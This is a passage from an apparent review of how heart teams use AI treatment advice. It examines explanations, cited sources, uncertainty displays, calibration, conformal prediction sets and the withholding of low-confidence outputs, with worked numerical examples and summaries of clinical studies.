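When the advice gives predicted risks under both treatments, the team still makes the judgement and can weigh a small difference in survival against a patient's wish for a quick recovery. But members may disagree about how large a difference matters, and a senior member can present the same two numbers as support for either choice. Guideline passages are easier to check, but they help least when the guidelines leave the choice open. A summary of the record might remind members of a fact they missed without steering them towards a treatment. If the summary omits a fact, however, a team with five minutes per patient is unlikely to find it in the full record.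 Researchers have yet to compare these forms of advice in heart teams.

Some hospitals may want to show both a risk score and a language model's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* describes quiz teams that received answers from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. But when they agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more often. Two programs that rely on the same clinical trials can make the same mistake, so a team should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

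### Reasons and sources

Showing the reasons for a recommendation can help a team catch errors. If a program recommends TAVI because the patient is frail, but the surgeon met him yesterday and found him fit, the team knows to reject the advice. Reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, and team members who already agree with it can use them as arguments.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Of the 13 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, covered 140 studies, 53 of which looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, explanations or confidence scores made the AI easier to understand and improved accuracy,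 but 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. Only 26 of the 140 studies concerned treatment decisions or planning, and only four of those measured patients' clinical outcomes.

Explanations may also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed and which factors drive it. The 16 clinicians felt more confident with it and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively than junior ones. In a heart team, unjustified confidence could do harm because confident members are more likely to persuade the others.

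Citations present the same problem in a sharper form. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 736 questions about skin disease in total. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How they used the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the sources:

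| | At least one source seemed to support the advice | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The researchers did not randomise the sources, so the table can't show that the sources caused the difference. Physicians who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. An interface trial could test the effect of sources by showing some teams advice with sources and other teams the same advice without them.

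### What wrong advice does

Many evaluations include too little wrong advice to measure its effect. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) included some in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where they tested their software, which highlights relevant behaviours in a child's record and suggests whether the child has autism. Clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the software, they were right in 62.5% of cases where its suggestion was correct and 40.0% where it was wrong.

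The second figure is very uncertain. The published rates imply that it comes from about ten decisions, of which four were right. Trainees got all of theirs wrong, but they made only about four. The software was wrong about only two of the eight children, and those cases may have been harder. A fair comparison would be with other clinicians who judged the same two children without the software.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether 105 physicians would learn from experience that an AI was unreliable. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to an imaginary drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians found out immediately whether each patient had recovered.

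The physicians still trusted the labels. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50. One reason may be that a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and physicians did not notice that either.

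Heart teams have even less chance of learning this way, especially if they always follow the algorithm, and deaths that might reveal a problem can take years to occur. A hospital therefore can't rely on the team to notice bad advice through experience. Interface trials could test whether regular reports on the algorithm's errors help. Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on their performance with an AI, and only one that followed their use of it over time.

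### What an interface trial must show

A better interface should help teams accept more correct advice without also accepting more wrong advice. As with displays A and B earlier, we can't tell whether an interface does this from overall accuracy alone.

If convincing sources caused the whole difference in the citation study, they raised acceptance of right advice by 43 percentage points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 57 points. In that study, right advice could have corrected 171 wrong answers, and wrong advice put 48 right answers at risk. Convincing sources would therefore lead to about 73 more corrections and 27 more new mistakes, a clear gain in accuracy.

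In the earlier example of 200 heart patients, only the algorithm was right about 40 and only the team was right about 30. If the same changes applied there, the sources would lead the team to correct 17 more decisions and change 17 others from right to wrong. Average accuracy would not change, but 17 patients would get the wrong treatment because of the advice.

An interface trial therefore needs two main results: that teams accept correct advice more often than with the comparison display, and that any fall in their rejection of wrong advice is smaller than a margin set beforehand. The second result requires many wrong recommendations, because a trial with only ten could not rule out even a large fall in rejection. Past cases can supply them.

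Both displays should use the same stored output for each case, and the trial also needs teams that decide without advice. Without those teams, the trial can't show whether the better display is any better than no advice, and the sepsis experiment illustrates that it may not be. The researchers should also report results separately for cases in which one member privately disagreed and was right. If a new display leads teams to overrule that member more often, it has made them worse at catching their own mistakes, even if meetings are shorter and end in agreement.

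## Showing uncertainty

A program might recommend CABG and add "confidence: 85%". The surgeon could take this to mean that 85% of such patients survive the operation. The cardiologist could think that CABG has an 85% chance of being the better treatment. The developers may mean that the program has matched the heart team in 85% of similar cases, or only that it gave the same answer in 85 of 100 runs. A team can't use the figure sensibly without knowing which of these it means.

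In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 programs already in use. The most common format, used in 68 programs, was a probability alone, and only a handful added an interval. One program screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and gives results such as 31%. Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnoea, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's sleeping time.

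### Five kinds of uncertainty

A display for a heart team may need to express five different things, each of which calls for a different response:

| Kind | For a patient who could have PCI or CABG | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | Nobody knows whether he will be among those who die | Explain the risk to him |
| Imprecision in the estimate | A model built on other patients would give a somewhat different risk | Give little weight to small differences |
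| Unfamiliarity | The model's data included few or no patients like him | Rely on its own judgement |
| Missing inputs | Nobody has measured his kidney function | Order the test |
| Disagreement among experts | Specialists who read the same record choose differently | Discuss the case longer and ask what he prefers |

Chance would remain even if the model were perfect. If the 74-year-old in the worked example has a 27.4% risk of dying within ten years of bypass surgery, no amount of data about other people will show whether he will die within that time.

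Imprecision arises because researchers build a model on a limited number of patients. They can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, then rebuilding the model and using it to predict a given person's risk. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of that person's predictions forms an interval. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, did this for two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of them. For one person, the model built on 500 patients predicted a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

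Imprecision can also change the best estimate. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man's risk of prostate cancer was 5.1% according to the model's equation but 4.7% when averaged over the rebuilt models. He wanted a biopsy if his risk was at least 5%, so the two figures led to opposite decisions. The same could happen to a heart patient close to the edge of equipoise.

Bootstrapping gives wider intervals for people with rare combinations of characteristics, but the intervals don't reflect characteristics the model has no input for. For example, if the model has no input for a muscle disease that makes recovery from surgery dangerous, a man with the disease would get the same risks and interval as an otherwise identical man without it. The display should therefore list the conditions and kinds of patient that the model's data did not cover.

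Uncertainty caused by missing inputs is the easiest kind to act on. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype display that gives a range for a patient's risk of sepsis and suggests which missing laboratory tests would narrow it most. Six clinicians tried the prototype and welcomed it, but that is too small a group to show whether it improves decisions. A heart team's version could show the recommendation for a low and a normal value of the missing measurement. If the recommendation is the same for both, the team need not delay treatment for the test.

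A display could show disagreement among experts by reporting how a panel voted on similar cases. But specialists can share a mistaken habit, so a 70% vote for CABG does not mean there is a 70% chance that CABG is better.

A single confidence figure doesn't show why a recommendation is uncertain. One patient might get "60% confidence" because his kidney function result is missing, in which case he needs a blood test. Another might get the same figure because specialists disagree about cases like hers, and she needs a conversation about what matters to her.

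### Calibration

A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% have the event. AUC, the most common performance measure in the review by Gray and colleagues, does not measure calibration because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model doubled every patient's stated risk, its AUC would stay the same.

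Such an error can change a recommendation. Suppose a patient's predicted mortality is 8 points lower with CABG, but patients at his hospital die half as often as the model predicts with either treatment. The true difference is 4 points, which is below the 4.5-point threshold, so he is in equipoise even though the program recommends CABG.

An error that affects only one treatment is worse. Five-year mortality after PCI was 13.8% in SYNTAX but 8.1% in SYNTAX II. If the 74-year-old's predicted risk after PCI were too high by the same proportion, it should be 25.1% instead of 42.7%. PCI would then look slightly safer than CABG, which has a predicted risk of 27.4%. Surgery has probably improved too, so this calculation doesn't show that he should have a stent, but it does show how out-of-date data can make a prediction misleading even when its interval is narrow.

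Researchers can check a model's calibration by comparing its predicted risks with what happened to new patients. Riley and colleagues show such a check for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk was between about 25% and 45%. A narrow interval around 20% would have made the wrong figure look reliable.

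### One patient in five displays

The same prediction for the 74-year-old could appear in at least five ways:

| Display | What the team sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | CABG better |
| Two risks | Death within ten years: 42.7% after PCI, 27.4% after CABG |
| Difference with an interval | Risk 15.3 points lower with CABG (illustrative range 5 to 26) |
| Counts | Of 100 patients like him, 43 die within ten years after PCI and 27 after CABG |
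| Equipoise band | A mark at 15.3 on a scale, well beyond a shaded band that ends at 4.5 |

The interval for the difference is illustrative, because the published example does not include one. Masuda and colleagues calculated the ten-year difference from both a CT scan and an angiogram in 57 patients, and the gaps between the two results had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A rough 95% range is therefore 15.3 ± 1.96 × 5.2. This range covers only the choice of scan, and a proper interval would also include the imprecision of the model.

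The recommendation is the quickest to read, but it would be the same for a patient with a difference of 4.6 points. The two risks give more information. For example, they show that he has more than a one-in-four chance of dying within ten years even with the better treatment.

The display should give an interval for the difference in risk between treatments, because separate intervals for each treatment's risk can mislead. Suppose the intervals are 33% to 53% for PCI and 17% to 37% for CABG. The two predictions share most of their inputs, so they will often be too high or too low together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 22 points. If the errors are independent, it runs from about 1 to 29. A team that sees only the separate intervals can't work out which applies, and might conclude from the overlap that the model can't separate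 the treatments.

The difference alone doesn't show how high the risks are. A fall from 18.3% to 3% is also 15.3 points, but a patient might feel quite differently about it.

Many people understand counts more easily than percentages, and Gray and colleagues recommend using them more widely. They also warn that counts describe an average over similar patients, while the decision concerns one person. Rounding causes a small problem, because 43 minus 27 is 16, not 15.3. A larger problem is that the 16 extra survivors are a net figure. The model can't distinguish between surgery that saves 16 patients and harms nobody, and surgery that saves 26 but kills 10 who would have survived with stents.

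The equipoise band shows whether the uncertainty matters for the choice. For the 74-year-old, the whole illustrative range lies beyond the band. Among Masuda and colleagues' patients, the average ten-year difference was 8.0 points. For a patient at that average, the same method gives a range from −2 to 18 points, which begins inside the band and ends far outside it, so a second look at the images could change the result.

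The band should be labelled with the period it covers, because the 4.5-point threshold is based on deaths within five years and differences grow over time. A symmetrical band from −4.5 to 4.5 would wrongly imply that the rule recommends PCI below −4.5. Arbitrary thresholds are common. In the review by Gray and colleagues, 17 of the 35 papers that explained their rule for sorting patients into categories used one.

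Showing an interval is useful when the team can do more than choose the treatment with the lower estimated risk, such as repeat a scan or let the patient's preference decide. Without such options, the display could reasonably omit the interval, because the best estimate already indicates which treatment has the lower risk. Heart teams can often do both, so the best starting point for them is probably to show the difference in risk between treatments with an interval and an equipoise band.

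Riley and colleagues advise against showing intervals to every patient by default, because a risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty and a second layer can confuse or worry people. However, members of patient groups told them that they would generally want to know how uncertain their own prediction was.

### Prediction sets

A display can also list every treatment that the program can't rule out. This list is a prediction set. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the list so that it contains the right answer for a set share of patients, such as 90%. That share is the coverage. For a patient with aortic stenosis, the method works as follows:

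1. Train a model that gives probabilities for TAVI, SAVR and medicines.
2. Take 100 new patients for whom an expert panel has decided the right treatment. These are the calibration cases.
3. Give each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right treatment. If the panel chose SAVR and the model gave it 30%, the score is 0.70.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 91st as the cut-off. (The rank is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up.)
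5. For a future patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each treatment, and list every treatment for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 91st score is 0.80. The set then contains every treatment with a probability of at least 20%:

| Patient | TAVI | SAVR | Medicines | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | TAVI |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | TAVI, SAVR |
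| C | 40% | 30% | 30% | TAVI, SAVR, medicines |

The method works because the score of a future patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when ranked with the other 100, so the chance that it falls in the first 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model is poor, though the sets will then be larger. Studies also have to report the size of the sets, because listing all three treatments for every patient would give 100% coverage without helping anyone choose between them.

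The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the reference standard. If the calibration cases use the heart team's past decisions, the set will usually contain what the team would have chosen, whether or not that was best. Patient B's set means that the model can't predict which treatment the panel would choose. This is easy to mistake for equipoise, but the panel itself may have no doubt about its choice.

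### What 90% coverage leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of calibration cases that researchers might have collected. A hospital collects one set and keeps using it, so its own coverage may be higher or lower. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues showed this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), using a model that classifies images of bowel tissue. With a 90% target and only ten cases per set, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%.

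Theory predicts almost exactly this. With ten cases, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% if all ten happen to come from the lowest 85% of possible scores, and the chance of that is 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7%. More cases reduce the variation:

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Time to collect at ten patients a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 1 week |
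| 100 | 3.0 points | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | about 2 years |

With 100 calibration cases each, 95% of hospitals would have true coverage between roughly 84% and 95%. A thousand cases would make this range much narrower, but practice may change while a hospital collects them, and the coverage guarantee depends on future patients resembling the calibration cases.

Coverage can also be much lower for some patients than for others. In a group of 1,000 patients, 800 of them over 75, the sets might contain the right treatment for 760 of the older patients (95%) but only 140 of the 200 younger ones (70%). Overall coverage would still be 90%. The choice between TAVI and SAVR is often hardest for the younger patients.

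A program can also have high overall coverage while failing every patient who needs a rare treatment. If medicines are right for 10% of patients, a program that always lists TAVI and SAVR has 90% coverage but never lists the right treatment for that 10%. Using a separate cut-off for each treatment group would help, but each cut-off would be based on fewer cases. With 20 cases in a group, the standard deviation of its coverage is about 6 percentage points.

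A variant of the method would suit a staged reveal, because the team makes its own list first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use one cut-off to remove options from the human's list and another to add options to it. The first limits how often the program removes a right answer, and the second sets how often it should recover one that the human missed. In tests on images, medical text and numerical data, the joint sets had higher coverage, fewer options, or both, compared with the sets that the human or the program made alone.

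The second cut-off would be a problem for a heart team because it uses only the calibration cases in which the team's list missed the right treatment. If the list includes the right treatment for 90 of 100 patients, only ten cases remain, the same number that worked badly in the tissue experiment. With eight or fewer cases and a target of 90%, the method can't set a finite cut-off and adds every option to the list.

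### Experiments with clinicians

Jackson and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and found only two on the effect of showing clinicians how certain an AI is. They say that in one, certainty figures improved diagnosis overall, although clinicians did worse when the stated certainty was high. The study's own counts contradict the claim that diagnosis improved overall.

In this study, Knoery, Bond and colleagues, in *SPICED-ACS*, asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff to read 36 heart tracings. For each one, they had to decide whether it showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most tracings came with an invented "certainty index for a STEMI". The paper gives the totals and the odds ratios for each level, which together imply these results:

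| Stated certainty of a STEMI | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | 727 | 574 (79%) |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 662 (81%) |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 678 (75%) |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 528 (65%) |
| Any figure | 2,535 | 1,868 (74%) |

In the study by Knoery and colleagues, 74% of readings were correct with a certainty figure and 79% without one, and the counts give an odds ratio of 0.75. The paper instead reports that the figure raised the odds of a correct reading (odds ratio 1.063, P = 0.004). A simple test on the counts also gives P = 0.004, so the paper probably reports the difference backwards.

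The poor result for high certainty is also hard to interpret. The figure gave the computer's certainty that a tracing showed a STEMI, and only 12 of the 36 tracings did, so a high figure may often have been wrong advice. Yet the paper reports no clear difference between correct and incorrect figures. The tracings with high figures may also have been harder to read. The counts are consistent with all 91 participants reading eight tracings without a figure and nine, ten and nine at the three certainty levels. If everyone saw the same figure on the same tracing, each level was tested on different tracings.

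The other study in the review was about chest X-rays. Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of the advice helped experts, but not other physicians, when the stated certainty was low. The researchers chose each certainty figure at random between 65% and 94%, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Neither study could therefore test the main reason for showing certainty, which is to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. A calculation shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example of 200 heart patients, the team alone was right about 150. Only the algorithm was right about 40 others, and only the team was right about 30. Suppose the team follows the algorithm when it reports high confidence and otherwise keeps its own decision:

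| Cases with high confidence | Corrected | Made wrong | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure tracks whether the advice is right | 32 of 40 | 8 of 30 | 174 of 200 (87%) |
| Figure is random | 20 of 40 | 15 of 30 | 155 of 200 (78%) |

The team behaves the same way in both rows. An experiment with invented certainty figures can show whether clinicians respond to them, but the benefit of showing them depends on figures from a real model, tested on the cases where the model disagrees with the team.

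Evidence on prediction sets is also limited. Noorani and colleagues cite an experiment by Babbar and colleagues in which advice given as a set improved people's accuracy. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) used a conformal method that put a band around the predicted probability of an infection and could return "I don't know". The 42 nurses they surveyed found the outputs valuable, but a survey of opinions can't show whether nurses would make better decisions.

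The band is also easy to misunderstand. The paper's guarantee applies to a number that stands for the true answer, 0.75 for an infection and 0.25 for no infection. It does not cover the patient's risk, but a nurse would naturally read the band as a range for that risk.

### What a trial must show

Before a trial compares displays, the hospital needs evidence that the figures are calibrated for its own patients. Clinicians would take too long to learn this from experience. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians get no immediate feedback to help them adjust their trust.

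One hospital may not have enough records to check its predictions. Suppose it has 200 past PCI patients with an average predicted five-year mortality of 15%. Chance alone could move the observed rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 4.5 points that separate equipoise from a recommendation. Reducing this margin to 1 point would take about 4,900 patients, so hospitals will usually have to pool their data. Even then, they can check each treatment's predictions only in patients who had that treatment. Checking the predicted difference between treatments properly requires data from randomised trials.

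The trial should then test whether team members understand the display by asking questions that have correct answers. For the 74-year-old, it could ask how many of 100 similar patients would be alive ten years after CABG (the answer is 73). For patient B, it could ask whether the set means that TAVI and SAVR are equally good (the answer is no). Members should answer alone, because a group can answer correctly when only one member understands the display.

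Finally, the display has to change decisions in the right cases. For example, two patients may both have a predicted difference of 8 points in favour of CABG, one with an interval from 6 to 10 and the other with an interval from −2 to 18. For the second patient, teams that see the intervals should order a useful test or follow the patient's preference more often than teams that see only the 8-point difference. For the first, both groups should make similar decisions. If teams that see the intervals hesitate over both patients, the display has made them more cautious in general without helping them distinguish precise estimates from imprecise ones.

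## Withholding unreliable outputs

When a display shows uncertainty, the heart team still has to decide how much weight to give the advice. With selective output, also called deferral or abstention, the software shows its advice only when a reliability measure passes a threshold, so the team doesn't have to weigh advice that falls below it. The program in the PROTEUS trial did a simple version of this by rejecting a quarter of the heart scans for poor image quality.

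Withholding bad advice prevents it from misleading the team. For this to work, the uncertainty measure has to identify the bad advice, and the specialists have to decide as well when advice is withheld as they would if the program did not exist.

### How it works

For each patient, the software goes through four steps:

1. Produce the advice and store it.
2. Calculate a reliability score.
3. Compare the score with a threshold that the researchers fixed before the study.
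4. Show the advice if the score passes. Otherwise, show whatever the hospital has chosen to put in its place.

The score can come from several measures, each with its own blind spot:

| Reliability measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | The model gives CABG a probability of 92% | Patients unlike any in its data |
| Distance from the training data | The patient is 48, and almost everyone in the data was over 70 | Mistakes about typical patients |
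| Missing inputs | Nobody has measured his kidney function | Inputs that are present but wrong |
| Disagreement between repeated runs | Only seven of ten runs recommend CABG | Mistakes the model makes every time |

A hospital can combine simple checks with confidence ranking, and the simple checks may provide much of the benefit. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, from October 2026, tested programs that outline liver tumours on scans. One program returned a blank outline for 22 patients. Leaving those patients out raised its average overlap with the true outlines from 0.37 to 0.45 (1 is perfect). Ranking the scans by confidence gave no further improvement until the researchers withheld more than about a fifth of them.

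The easiest way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it how sure it is, but the answer may be useless. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on questions about medical images. On the hardest set, one model was right 24% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 66 percentage points. Retraining the models to state better-calibrated confidence helped on other questions, but on the hardest ones no method they tested could separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

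In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose each of 551 simulated emergency patients, based on real records, five times. Agreement between the five runs separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the model's internal probabilities did (AUC 0.86 versus 0.75).

When the score fails, the interface can show the team nothing, a notice, a notice with the reason, or the patient's data without the advice. Showing nothing is the least distracting, but the team can't tell withheld advice from a computer fault, and a team that usually gets advice will notice that it's missing. Giving the reason helps most when the team can act on it, for example by ordering a missing test. Showing the data alone still gives the team a summary of the record, but if the program's recommendation is unreliable, its summary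 may be wrong too.

### Coverage against error

For selective output, coverage is the share of cases in which the team sees advice, which is not the same as the coverage of a prediction set. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually makes the remaining advice more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives these figures for a model run on hospital records, with no clinicians involved:

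| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the outputs shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this model as 93% accurate, even though at that threshold it would give no output for 97% of cases. An accuracy figure for selective output therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of cases that get an output.

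Zhang and colleagues' result looks much better. At their threshold, the program kept 49.4% of the cases, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were right. The counts imply that three errors remained among the 272 cases kept, and that 49 of the 279 withheld diagnoses were wrong and 230 were correct. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well doctors handle those 279 patients. The study did not test this, as physicians only checked a sample of the diagnoses against the records.

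Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, got almost the same result from a single run of a different program. The program was right in 98.5% of the cases in which it was most confident, which made up 49.3% of the total. A single run took about two seconds, so checking reliability this way takes far less time than running a language model five times. But 437 of the 546 cases came from the same benchmark, so the two results are not independent. The test also used past records, and no clinician made decisions with the program's advice.

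Withholding low-confidence outputs may leave a team with the advice it needs least. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, another 2026 study without clinician users, a model classified gut images at a different resolution from its training images. Keeping only the most confident quarter of its predictions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%, but most of the gain came from normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter, and most of the work of finding abnormalities remained in the withheld three-quarters.

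The burden of withholding an output depends on what happens next. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (October 2026) reports that giving up 1.8 percentage points of coverage lowered the error rate of the remaining outputs by 1.16 points. Withholding those outputs adds almost no burden if a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, but much more if the patient has to come back for another scan. A heart team discusses every referred patient, so a withheld recommendation should add little to its work unless the notice prompts extra tests or a longer discussion.

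All these figures come from trying thresholds on data the researchers already had. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* distinguishes such a retrospective curve from a real test, in which researchers fix the threshold on one set of cases and apply it to another. A threshold chosen because it looks best will usually do somewhat worse on new patients. The figures are also subject to chance, and with three errors among 272 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.2%.

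### Why a confident model can be wrong

A model that chooses between TAVI, SAVR and medicines gives the three options probabilities that add up to 100% for every patient. Suppose it was trained on patients over 75, among whom bad lungs nearly always meant TAVI. It could then give a 50-year-old with bad lungs a 95% probability for TAVI, and none of the three probabilities would show that the training data contained nobody like him.

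One way to identify unreliable outputs is to disturb the model slightly and check whether its answer changes. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, ran a chest X-ray model 30 times per image, switching off random parts of it each time. Using the spread of the 30 answers alongside the model's ordinary confidence raised the AUC for detecting its errors from 0.74 to 0.77. The gain is small, and many confident errors would still be missed.

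Hauke and colleagues then passed the results to an AI agent, which could either accept each finding or ask for a check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. On the less reliable findings, the agent made confident misdiagnoses in 8.5% of cases when it received raw numbers and 2.7% when it received a simple flag for a high risk of error. With the flag, it also asked for checks on 84% of these findings, compared with 66% with raw numbers, so part of the improvement came from accepting fewer findings. No clinicians took part, and doctors may respond differently, but the result is a reason to test the flag against raw numbers with them.

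Confidence is also unreliable for uncommon conditions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) analysed models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays, again without clinicians. For the main model, withholding uncertain predictions lowered the AUC from 0.739 to an average of 0.705 across the withholding thresholds, although it should have made the remaining predictions more accurate.

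The researchers blame poor calibration among patients who had the condition, for whom the error averaged 49 percentage points, compared with 2 points overall. Part of that gap comes from measuring calibration only among patients who have the condition. If 10% of patients have a condition and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest, a well-calibrated model will be 90% sure that each patient does not have it, and will be wrong about every patient who does.

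A rule that withholds uncertain answers still lets these confident errors through. As with prediction sets, patients who need an uncommon treatment, such as medicines alone, are at particular risk. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two other studies in which medical models rarely withheld answers when doing so mattered clinically.

A misleading document can also lead a program to make a wrong decision with high confidence. Bao and colleagues found four such decisions by their program and traced each to a single imaging report. A check for missing inputs would not have flagged any of these cases.

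### An example with 200 patients

Suppose a heart team discusses 200 new patients and the reliability score passes for 150 of them. These invented figures show how often the team makes the right decision:

| Reliability score | Patients | Team alone | Team with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 150 | 126 (84%) | 132 (88%) |
| Fails | 50 | 30 (60%) | 27 (54%) |
| All | 200 | 156 (78%) | 159 (79.5%) |

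Showing all the advice gives 159 right decisions. Withholding it for the 50 patients with low scores gives 132 + 30 = 162 (81%), if the team decides those cases as it would have alone. Withholding therefore doubles the program's benefit, from three patients to six.

The threshold works here because the advice made the team's decisions worse in those 50 cases. Advice that is right 65% of the time could still help a team that would be right in only 55% of such cases, and more accurate advice could harm a more accurate team. A hospital therefore can't choose the best threshold from the algorithm's accuracy alone.

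Detecting the improvement from 79.5% to 81% takes about 11,000 decisions per arm, assuming 80% power, a two-sided 5% significance level and independent decisions. The study needs this many because the 150 patients with passing scores get the same advice in both arms, so their decisions add noise to the comparison without providing information about withholding.

Comparing only the patients with low scores requires about 1,065 decisions per arm, given that the team is right in 54% of these cases with the advice and 60% without it. Only a quarter of patients have low scores, so finding 1,065 of them means screening about 4,300 consecutive patients. A live trial that randomises patients needs about 4,300 in each arm, while a review of past cases can use the same patients in both.

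The smaller number holds only if withholding changes nothing in the 150 cases where the team still sees advice. The expected gain also depends on teams treating withheld advice as if it had never existed. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

### When people treat silence as a signal

In an early experiment, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether there was an animal in photographs from the Serengeti. The researchers had an AI model that sorted such photographs, and a rule that passed a photograph to a person when the model's score fell in a range where people tended to be more accurate. Each participant judged 80 of these difficult photographs under four conditions:

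| | No notice | Notice that the AI had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer hidden | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| AI's answer shown | about 56% correct | about 59% correct |

(The paper gives the first row, and its averages imply the second.)

The notice helped, perhaps because people looked harder at a photograph they expected to be difficult. The AI's answer did harm even though the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. Before seeing its answers, people were already more likely to agree with the AI where it was right, so the answers could change more minds where it was wrong.

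The main experiment with clinicians had a less reassuring result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 US hospital clinicians to treat patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause this condition, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. An AI gave a score for each cause.

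Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, chance decided whether the clinician saw all the scores or a version that hid the unreliable ones behind the words "the model defers to you". The results for the unreliable scores were:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
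| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad advice. Every clinician in the group with withheld scores had first confirmed that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, so a one-line explanation was not enough to prevent these misses.

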